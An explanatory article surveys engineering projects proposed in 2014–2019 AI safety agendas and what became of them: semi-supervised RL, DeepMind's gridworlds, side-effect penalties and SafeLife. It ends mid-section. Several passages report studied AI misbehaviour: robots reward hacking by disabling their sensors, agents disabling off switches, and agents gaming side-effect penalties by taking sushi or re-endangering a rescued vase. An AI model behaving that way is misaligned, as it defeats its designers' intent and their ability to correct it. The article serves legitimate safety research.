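# What became of the engineering projects proposed in early AI safety research agendas (2014–2019)

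## What did AI safety researchers propose to build from 2014 to 2019?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing unintended harm. It developed into a technical field in the mid-2010s, and much of its early literature consists of research agendas, in which researchers set out problems they thought other people should work on. Nine of the better-known agendas appeared between 2014 and 2019, mostly from two non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute, and from researchers at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and a few universities. Some agendas proposed theorems to prove, while others proposed things to build, such as small simulated worlds for testing software, new training methods, or games in which volunteers argue with each other before a judge.

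### The AI of the time

Most of the agendas concern agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in a simulated or real environment. At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as a push of the joystick. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the designers also give the agent a number at each step, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In an Atari game, the obvious reward is the change in score. Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive, so the quantity to maximise is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

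The policy is normally a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that turns an input (the pixels) into an output (a probability for each joystick move). Training adjusts these values slightly, over a great many examples, in whatever direction improves the result. The designers therefore control the behaviour only indirectly, through the reward and the training procedure, and they cannot easily tell from the values what the network has learned. If the reward leaves out something they care about, training does not push the agent to take it into account.

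The best-known AI systems of those years played games. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited as recent progress a system that played a wide variety of Atari games well, another that had beaten a champion at Go, and networks that wrote captions for images. There were no capable chatbots. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted AI systems that could argue in ordinary language, but in *AI safety via debate* (2018) they judged dialogue models still "far from human performance" and planned their first experiments around pictures. Safety experiments in this period usually involved an agent that had learned to do one thing in a small simulated world.

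### Problems and projects

One problem is how to avoid side effects, meaning damage that an agent does to its surroundings because its goal does not mention them. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Someone can agree that this problem needs solving and still have no idea how to start.

An engineering project is a proposal specific enough that one could later check whether anyone built the thing or ran the experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described one for the problem of avoiding side effects. Researchers would build a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and fill it with obstacles, such as vases. They would rearrange the obstacles at random for every attempt, so that the agent could not just memorise a route, and test whether it learned to leave them alone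 without being explicitly told to.

Much of the writing in the agendas falls between the two. Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the agent for the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. They note that such an agent would resist every change, including changes that happen naturally or that other people cause. This is a useful idea for a method, but it isn't yet a project because they don't say where to try it or what to look for.

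### Theory and broad priorities, 2014–2015

MIRI published the earliest of the nine agendas, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to make a smarter-than-human machine that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to keep the machine cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes.

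They held that theory had to come first, and compared the problem to chess. Nobody could have good grounds for trusting a chess program until someone had described the game as a tree of moves and replies, as Claude Shannon did in 1950, even though no computer can search the whole tree. Their six topics are therefore questions of logic, probability and decision theory. One of the smaller puzzles is to find a set of preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, but has no motive to cause or prevent the press. The solution would be mathematical, and the agenda contains no engineering project. They left out program verification, perhaps the topic closest to ordinary software engineering, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

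The next agenda was far broader. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a conference that the Future of Life Institute had organised, and nearly 7,000 people signed the open letter that accompanied the priorities. The authors wanted research that would make AI more beneficial to society as well as more capable. Their list runs from forecasts of the labour market and liability law for self-driving cars to four areas of computer science:

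- verification (did the builders build the system right?)
- validity (did they build the right system?)
- security against intruders
- control (can people still correct the system once it is running?)

Russell and colleagues suggest building containers for AI systems that might misbehave, and "reliable and secure test beds" for systems at various levels of ability. But they mention these only in passing and give no designs, so nobody could tell today whether a given piece of software was the test bed they had in mind.

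### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016

Amodei and colleagues, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote for people who were already training neural networks. They thought arguments about superintelligent agents tended to become speculative and imprecise, so they proposed to study accidents instead, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real AI system. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot, and they sorted their five problems by where its designers go wrong.

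The designers may write down the wrong goal. That can lead to side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. It can also lead to reward hacking, where the robot gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' intention. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

In other cases, the designers may know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the system is doing it. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers but put aside a lost phone, and it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising a system on tasks that are too expensive or too hard for people to check directly.

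An agent with the right goal can still learn in ways that cause harm. An RL agent learns partly by trying things out, and safe exploration is the problem of keeping it from trying something disastrous. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is the difference between the conditions of training and those of use. What the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it may continue with full confidence because it does not detect the change.

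"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that these problems would grow because RL was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and people were handing more control to automated systems. The paper called its suggestions for side effects and reward hacking preliminary. Little earlier work existed on those two problems, whereas safe exploration already had a sizeable literature.

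"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the easiest of the nine agendas to check against later work, because each of its five problem sections ends with a paragraph headed "Potential Experiments". Some of the proposals are more precise than others. For scalable oversight, the paper proposes testing whether an agent that sees its reward on only a random 10% of attempts can learn to balance a pole on a cart nearly as quickly as one that sees it every time, which is close to a finished experimental design. For safe exploration, it proposes a "truly broad set of environments" with many kinds of catastrophe, but how broad the set must be is a matter of judgment.

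MIRI's second agenda, by Taylor and three colleagues, dates from the same year. Unlike the first, it started from machine learning, and several of its eight topics overlap with the five problems above. The topic "impact measures" deals with side effects, and Taylor and colleagues say that "inductive ambiguity identification" poses the same underlying technical challenge as distributional shift.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" differs from the agenda of Amodei and colleagues in requiring solutions that would work for systems much more capable than any in existence. This ruled out methods that relied on the system being too weak to find a loophole. The paper fairly described the agenda of Amodei and colleagues as the more concrete of the two. The one clear thing to build among its own eight topics is a series of Atari-style games with deliberate glitches, on which researchers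 could compare ways of getting a high score without exploiting the bugs.

### Learning from people, 2018–2019

Most of the later agendas deal with how to train a system to do what people want when people cannot easily check its work.

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Since no system could yet argue in prose, they suggested testing the parts separately. People could debate the content of a photograph that the judge cannot see. Researchers could also measure whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people tend to be biased. The eventual goal was for trained agents to debate in natural language before a human judge.

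At DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built their programme around the reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how a person would rate a behaviour. An RL agent then learns from the rewards that this network hands out. The plan assumes that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. The authors called their direction "shovel-ready" and gave a recipe for starting:

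1. Take a game that already has a score, and hide the score from the learning algorithm.
2. Use the hidden score to imitate a person's feedback, and train the reward model on that feedback.
3. Compare the reward model with the real score to see how much of it the model has recovered.

Leike and colleagues proposed applying the procedure repeatedly for tasks that people cannot judge unaided, so that agents trained on narrower tasks help a person evaluate the next agent. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and a person rates it with help from other agents that summarise the plot, check the spelling and trace how the characters develop.

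MIRI announced a change in its research in 2017, and Nate Soares described it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The new work involved a good deal of programming, but Soares gave few details because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private by default.

In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, proposed studying debate with people in every role, so that the research would not have to wait for better language models. The same year, Owain Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller proposed three projects in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) repeatedly trains a model to answer directly questions that it could previously answer only by splitting them into easier ones. The projects apply IDA to solving mathematics problems, predicting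 what computer programs will do, and deciding how much computation to use on each question.

### Counting the proposals

A proposal counts as an engineering project if its authors name something to build or an experiment to run, and say what kind of task, system or group of people to try it on. Successive stages of one experiment, such as a toy problem followed by an Atari game, count as one project. Experiments that the authors had already run when they published do not count, so a small test of debate on images of handwritten digits is excluded.

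This count also excludes methods proposed without a trial. Amodei and colleagues suggest "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an agent trying to hack its reward, but they name no system in which to install them. Their agenda still contains six projects in five sections, because the section on distributional shift proposes both a speech recogniser that detects when its transcriptions may be wrong and a simulated world in which an agent must act on speech it may have misheard.

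By this rule, the nine agendas contain sixteen engineering projects, not counting whatever MIRI planned in private. The total depends partly on judgement. Counting every stage separately would raise the number in *Concrete Problems* from six to about ten. The count of two for Leike and colleagues is the least certain, because they describe a whole direction of research and only two parts of it have a definite procedure and an example task.

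| Date | Authors | Buildable proposals | What they wanted built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein (MIRI) | 0 | Mathematical theory only |
| 2015 | Russell and colleagues (Future of Life Institute priorities) | 0 | Containers and test beds, in passing |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues (Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley) | 6 | Simulated worlds, RL with scarce rewards, a speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure |
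| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues (MIRI) | 1 | Atari-like games with deliberate glitches |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues (OpenAI) | 3 | Debates between people, and later between AI systems, before a human judge |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues (DeepMind) | 2 | Reward models for games with a hidden score; agents that help people to judge other agents |
| 2018 (announced 2017) | Soares (MIRI) | Unknown | Software, mostly undisclosed |
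| 2019 | Irving and Askell (OpenAI) | 1 | Debate experiments with people in every role |
| 2019 | Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller | 3 | Machine-learning systems trained by IDA |

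## How can one judge whether a proposal was carried out and mattered?

Sixteen proposals are few enough to check one by one, but the results depend heavily on how closely later work must match a proposal to count. Researchers almost never run an experiment exactly as someone else described it, so a reviewer who requires an exact match will conclude that nearly all the proposals failed. If anything similar counts, nearly all of them succeeded, because somebody has by now built something similar to most ideas in machine learning. It therefore helps to set the standard before looking at what happened.

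### From a proposal to a verdict

The check has five steps:

1. Fix the text of the proposal. Only what the authors wrote at the time counts, including the tasks and quantities they named.
2. State what would count as done. For software, somebody must have made it and put it to use or released it. For an experiment, somebody must have run it and reported the outcome.
3. Search for attempts in papers that cite the agenda, in the authors' later work, and in code repositories and their change logs.
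4. Assign one of four verdicts.
5. Record the reason, as far as anyone has given one.

The four verdicts are:

- **Built as proposed:** somebody made the described thing or ran the described experiment, with the stated goal.
- **Built in changed form:** somebody made a recognisable descendant, with a different method, setting or goal.
- **Started and dropped:** work began and stopped before it reached the stated goal.
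- **Never started:** there is no public trace of anyone attempting it.

A project can count as "built as proposed" even if its results were disappointing, because an experiment that shows a method doesn't work has still been run. "Never started" describes only the public record, since somebody may have tried the idea without telling anyone.

A project might not have been carried out because it lacked money or because the one person who cared about it changed jobs. Another common reason is that work that didn't stem from the proposal reached the same goal or made the project unnecessary.

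### Descent and resemblance

That definition, like the verdict "built in changed form", depends on being able to tell whether a later project came from the proposal or only resembles it. This can be hard, because researchers who face the same problem often arrive at the same solution independently.

For example, *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) uses semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, for tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it finishes. This is a different problem from the one in the experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, although the two sound very similar. In that experiment, the experimenter hides the agent's reward on all but a tenth of its attempts. Rare rewards also make robots harder to train, so people would have worked on them without any AI safety agenda.

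Similar names can also mislead. In 2016 OpenAI added a group of "safety" tasks to Gym, its collection of practice tasks for RL, and in 2019 it released *Safety Gym*. However, Safety Gym measures whether agents respect safety constraints while they train, so it is relevant to the proposal on safe exploration, not the one on hidden rewards.

There are three tests of whether later work descended from a proposal, and none is conclusive alone. The easiest to apply is whether the later work cites the agenda. Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, including courtesy, so it matters whether they cite the agenda for the specific idea or as one of several papers about AI safety.

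Shared authorship is usually better evidence. Two of the six researchers who trained agents on people's judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they certainly knew what it proposed. But researchers have many ideas, and a later paper by the same people may not carry out their earlier proposal.

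Builders sometimes also state where their project came from. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* presents its nine small test worlds as building on a recent shift towards empirical testing, and cites *Concrete Problems* as the example. This is good evidence that the agenda influenced the researchers, but weaker evidence that any single proposal did, since they credited a general shift and not a particular experiment.

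### Two questions about importance

Deciding whether a project was worth doing requires two judgements beyond the verdicts, one about the problem and one about the project.

Evidence that the problem mattered should come from outside the project. For example, people who had no interest in the agenda may have run into the same difficulty later, or developers may have spent time or money on it because their systems would not work otherwise.

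Whether a project contributed depends on what would have gone differently without it. This is harder to establish than whether the project was carried out, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is that another team used the work, for example by running its own agents in the project's simulated world, adopting its training method, or abandoning an approach because the project's experiment had shown that it failed.

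The importance of a problem and the success of an experiment proposed for it should be judged separately, because they often differ. A problem can become serious even if the experiment leads nowhere. In that case, the experiment shouldn't get credit for the problem's importance, and its failure doesn't show that the problem was unimportant.

A project may also contribute to something other than safety. Amodei and colleagues expected that a good way of learning from scarce rewards would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general. If engineers adopted such a method because it saved money, that would show that the project was useful, but not that it made any system safer.

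### Sources of error

Anyone who judges these proposals now knows which parts of machine learning flourished. That knowledge can make a loose sentence from 2016 look like a forecast of whatever succeeded, and make an abandoned project look obviously misguided from the start. Writing down the criterion before the search helps only partly, because whoever writes it also knows the outcome.

Vague wording makes it harder to judge whether a proposal was carried out. Christiano and Greg Brockman's *Concrete AI safety problems* (OpenAI, 2016), a short announcement of the agenda, illustrated safe exploration by asking whether an agent could learn to navigate without ever falling off a ledge. Thoma's *RL Agents* lists CliffWalking, a textbook exercise older than the agenda, among the tasks in Gym. On a loose enough reading, CliffWalking was already the proposed test.

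Good work can also be overlooked because its name has changed. Amodei and colleagues listed "supervised reward learning" as one way to learn from scarce rewards. It involves training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. This is very close to what Leike and colleagues later called reward modeling. A search for the agenda's term, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", could easily miss the most important later work on the idea.

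Some attempts were never written up. Researchers seldom publish failures, or successes too easy to interest a journal. Small attempts may survive only as code. For instance, the repository *safe grid agents* includes agents that implement semi-supervised RL, and a reviewer who read only papers would not find it.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. MIRI announced its policy of keeping results private, but companies can withhold results without saying so. If an organisation has said it is working on a project in private, it would be wrong to record the project as "never started", and "started and dropped" would be a guess. The verdict has to stay open until someone who was there describes what happened.

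### A worked example: hiding the reward on nine attempts in ten

The first step of the proposal on scalable oversight is specific enough to be a good test of the method. The agent would see its reward on a random 10% of episodes, where an episode is one attempt from start to finish. Amodei and colleagues suggested cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and pendulum swing-up, in which it swings a hanging pendulum upright.

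They also defined a baseline. One can throw away the episodes without a reward and apply ordinary RL to the rest. If ordinary RL needs $N$ episodes, this agent will need roughly $10N$, because it learns nothing from nine episodes in ten. A perfect method would need only $N$. The result of the experiment is therefore a ratio,

$$\frac{\text{episodes needed with 10\% of rewards}}{\text{episodes needed with all rewards}},$$

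which should fall somewhere between 1 and 10. Amodei and colleagues did not say what ratio counts as "nearly as quickly", but for the verdict this hardly matters, since anyone who ran the comparison and published the ratio would have carried out the proposal.

They thought success "quite likely" because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. In the version of Cartpole that Thoma describes, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 as long as the pole stays upright, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. A model that had seen a few rewards could fill in nearly all the missing ones.

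Training time was no obstacle either. Thoma trained an ordinary agent to the maximum score of 200 in 60 seconds. A smaller network, trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, averaged only 77, so a fair comparison would have to change only the rewards and repeat the training many times. This would still take only an afternoon.

#### The safety environments in OpenAI Gym

Some of the tools existed almost at once. In spring 2016, *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced Gym, which gave researchers a common interface to many different tasks and a website with scoreboards where users could post their results. In the announcement of 21 June 2016, Christiano and Brockman wrote that some of the agenda's problems were already being integrated into Gym. The safety tasks included a semi-supervised version of the pendulum task and a cartpole with an off switch.

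There is strong evidence that the Gym tasks came from the agenda, since John Schulman co-wrote both the agenda and the Gym paper, and the announcement connects the two. Only the pendulum task is relevant to this proposal. The off-switch task uses the same cart and pole, but it addresses a different problem, whether an agent will let people shut it down.

To run an experiment with the practice task, somebody still had to train agents on the pendulum with and without the missing rewards and compare how fast they learned. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI removed the safety tasks on 25 January 2018, about nineteen months after the announcement. The change reached users a week later in version 0.9.6, according to the *Gym Release Notes* kept online by the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that took over the software.

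OpenAI said it removed these tasks because it was not maintaining them, and it encouraged other people to set up new repositories for them. It removed the board games and the tasks for debugging and parameter tuning at the same time, so the decision was probably not a judgement on safety research in particular. A month later it added a set of robotics tasks.

#### The first paper on semi-supervised RL

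Meanwhile, Finn, Yu and colleagues at Berkeley had taken up the idea. Six months after the agenda, they published what they described as the first practical algorithm for it in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They were thinking of a robot that learns in a laboratory, where people can measure its performance, and then keeps practising in the outside world, where nobody is measuring.

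They therefore hid the reward by setting and not at random. Each task had a narrow range of labelled settings, in which the agent received its reward, and a wider range of unlabelled ones, in which it could practise but got no reward. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a policy with ordinary RL in the labelled settings.
2. Record what this policy does, and treat the recordings as demonstrations of good behaviour.
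3. Let the agent practise in the unlabelled settings. Alternately adjust a learned reward function, so that it favours the recorded behaviour over what the agent is doing now, and adjust the policy to earn more of this learned reward.

Step 3 needs a way to infer a reward from behaviour. Finn and colleagues assumed that a competent agent produces a run $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)),$$

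where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for the run and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Runs with a high reward are then exponentially more likely than runs with a low one, so the method looks for the reward function that makes the recorded runs most probable.

They tried this on four simulated robots. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded across a broad range of labelled and unlabelled settings. The last column, calculated from their counts of training runs, shows how much of the new method's training came with a reward.

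| Task | What was harder in the unlabelled settings | Ordinary RL, labelled settings only | New method | RL with the reward always visible | Training runs with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Taller obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% | 45% |
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | Much heavier arms | 75% | 98% | 80% | 18% |
| Reach a target seen in an image | Wider range of target positions | 69% | 92% | 100% | 16% |
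| Jump over a wall with a cheetah-like robot | Wall of 0.5 metres, up from 0.2 | 56% | 79% | 86% | 30% |

Practice without rewards clearly helped on all four tasks. On two of them, the new method beat an agent that could see the true reward everywhere. Finn and colleagues attributed this to the learned reward guiding the agent better than the true one did. But the experiments were small, and the results for three of the tasks are averages over just three repetitions.

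Finn and colleagues also tested the simplest approach on the agenda's list, which trains a network to predict the reward and then lets the agent learn from the predictions. It did worse than ordinary RL on the obstacle task (29% against 65%) and with the heavier arms (60% against 75%), but better on the jump (73% against 56%). These results don't show that it would have failed on cartpole, because the network in these tests had to predict rewards in settings unlike those it had learned from, whereas an agent that misses a random 90% of its rewards faces the same kind of episode throughout.

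The paper by Finn and colleagues passes the stronger form of the citation test because it names Christiano, and Amodei and colleagues, as having discussed semi-supervised RL as a research direction. None of its five authors had worked on the agenda.

#### The verdict, strict and lenient

On a strict reading, the proposal required someone to hide the reward on a random 90% of episodes in cartpole or the pendulum task and report how much longer the agent took to learn. The work by Finn and colleagues doesn't qualify, because they used neither task, always gave rewards on more than 10% of runs, and measured success in unfamiliar settings rather than speed of learning. The only remaining candidate is OpenAI's pendulum practice task, so the strict verdict is "started and dropped". A reviewer who did not count a practice task as an attempt would instead conclude "never started".

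A lenient reviewer would ask whether anyone took up the idea of an agent that learns from attempts whose reward it cannot see. Finn and colleagues did, they credited the agenda, and their method worked, so this reviewer would judge the proposal "built in changed form". An even looser standard, accepting any agent that learns from scarce feedback, would keep only the scarcity from the original design, and almost any later work on human feedback would meet it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, would have more than fulfilled the proposal, since they gave feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions.

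"Built in changed form" is the better verdict for the proposal as a whole. Amodei and colleagues called the cartpole test "extremely simple" and planned to move on to Atari games and then to rewards given by people, so they evidently cared more about learning from scarce rewards than about the cartpole and pendulum tasks themselves.

The problem did matter later, because people cannot rate everything an agent does in training, so Christiano and colleagues had to work with very little feedback. But there is no sign that the pendulum task or the 10% experiment helped them. A simpler explanation for the resemblance between the 2016 proposal and their later work is that both go back to Christiano. Amodei and colleagues took much of their discussion of semi-supervised RL from an informal essay he had already written. Christiano did not need a cartpole result to believe in the idea, and since everyone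 expected the experiment to succeed, there was little reason to finish it before trying something harder.

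## What came of the simulated worlds for side effects and unsafe exploration?

Two of the six projects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for simulated worlds in which an agent could do damage. The vase experiment, on side effects, was meant to have three stages. It would begin in a toy world of randomly placed obstacles. If an agent learned not to damage them, researchers would move on to real environments, where side effects would be more varied. Ultimately, whatever kept the agent from breaking vases should also work in "totally new applications".

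For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues wanted a suite of simulated worlds where careless agents would run into disasters, but where the disasters followed enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict and avoid them. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already offered something similar, but each had its own peculiar dangers, which an agent could memorise. They therefore asked for conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every world.

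In the vase world, the reward doesn't depend on the vases, so the agent has to avoid damage that it isn't penalized for. In the exploration worlds, by contrast, a catastrophe brings an extremely negative reward, and the difficulty is learning this without causing many catastrophes.

### DeepMind's gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) described the first of these simulated worlds, a set of nine from DeepMind. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In the typical world, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. Each world also has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what the designers actually want.

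One of the nine simulated worlds tests for side effects. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still push it back. The visible reward doesn't depend on the box, but the hidden score deducts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall.

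Another world tests safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which would break it. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should keep that distance above zero even while learning. Most of the other worlds deal with different problems, such as off switches and reward gaming.

Leike and colleagues trained two recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the box world, both learned to collect the visible reward without taking into account whether they could move the box back. On the island, both found the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues were not surprised by the box result, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for detecting harm that the reward left out.

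These worlds fall well short of both proposals. The box world has one box in one fixed layout, so an agent could pass by memorising a route, which the random vases were meant to prevent. The other proposal called for a broad suite of worlds, but there is only one island world. Leike and colleagues named larger and more realistic worlds, such as 3D ones with physics, as the next step.

### Penalties for damage that nobody listed

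The gridworlds did give researchers a place to test impact penalties, a topic that MIRI's 2016 agenda had also listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state with which to compare the actual state $s$, $d$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the severity of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a large enough reward has to be able to outweigh the penalty.

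Their own choice for $d$ was relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(s' \to x_i) - R(s \to x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are all the possible states, and $R(x \to y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't.

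A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. The robot can go anywhere in the room, so its position makes no difference. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so $d_{RR} = 0.5$. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four, so $d_{RR} = 0.75$.

Suppose the shortcut through one vase earns the robot 2 points more than the detour, and the penalty applies once. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, so the robot goes around. With any $\beta$ below 4, it breaks the vase.

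A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It equals 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or two, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the other. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, this measure failed in the box world. Pushing the box in either direction was strictly irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side of it, so the safe and unsafe routes received the same penalty.

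Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reachable states to achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions besides its task, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. In a later version, the reward is

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

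where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot does nothing, it could still get 10 points from one and 6 from the other, and if it breaks the vase, it could get 4 and 7. The average change is $(6 + 1)/2 = 3.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot would lose 3.5 points to gain 2, so it takes the detour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it would lose only 1.75, and the vase breaks.

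The auxiliary goals can be random, because damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once, probably including the one the designers meant to write down but didn't. In one of the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues needed only five randomly generated reward functions to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents with such a penalty did disable the switch. But a penalty on gains also discourages useful improvements.

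### Why the baseline matters

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but it can lead the agent to interfere with what others do. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so agents using this baseline with either relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

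The baseline can instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested a similar baseline, and it solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second world, the belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many of the agents put the vase back on the belt, which let them keep the 50 points and avoid further penalties. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, putting it back saves up to 15 points.

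Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing *at that step*. The agent is penalised for each effect only once, when it causes it, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. The table shows how agents with relative reachability or AUP behaved in the three worlds.

| World | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never acting | Compared with doing nothing at this step |
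|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the customer's sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Vase on a belt | Safe | Often puts the vase back | Safe |
| Box near a corner | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A side-effect penalty with the wrong baseline can be worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while agents with the wrong baseline scored 0.

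The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel means a crash. An agent whose actions are compared with that crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Amodei and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty in 2016 with the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

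These experiments also gave the agents help that they wouldn't have outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. They chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each world by trying eight values and keeping the one that gave the best hidden score. The agent never saw that score, but the designers had to know which side effect they were looking for.

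Exact relative reachability also can't be computed for larger worlds, because it compares every state with every other. Two vases, each intact or broken, give four possible states, but twenty give more than a million states and about a trillion pairs to compare.

### SafeLife

In December 2019, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, introduced the world that came closest to the vase proposal. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its task is to build patterns in blue squares or remove red cells.

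Green patterns serve as the vases. They are often fragile and sit among the things the agent has to work on, but the reward doesn't depend on them. The levels are randomly generated, so an agent can't rely on a memorised layout. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells and make the world unpredictable. Wainwright and Eckersley asked whether an agent can learn not to disrupt its environment without explicit instruction, which is almost the same question as in the 2016 proposal.

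They measured side effects by comparing the board after the agent's visit with the board as it would have developed without the agent, and calculating how much the green cells had shifted. They intended this measure only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn only to pass the test.

Wainwright and Eckersley's first agents were competent but destructive. On levels without spawners, an agent trained to remove red cells completed 76% of its task and did 27% of the possible damage to green patterns. They then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With the penalty at strength 1, the agent completed 70% of its task and did 19% of the possible damage. At strength 2, it completed 53% and did 10%.

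The same penalty increased the damage when spawners were present. The penalised agent destroyed new yellow cells to return the board to its starting state, and at a penalty strength of 0.5 the disturbance to the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%. This is the sushi problem in a much larger world. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty cut its success from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

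### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this setting. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the original method, so they used a single auxiliary reward and trained the agent as follows:

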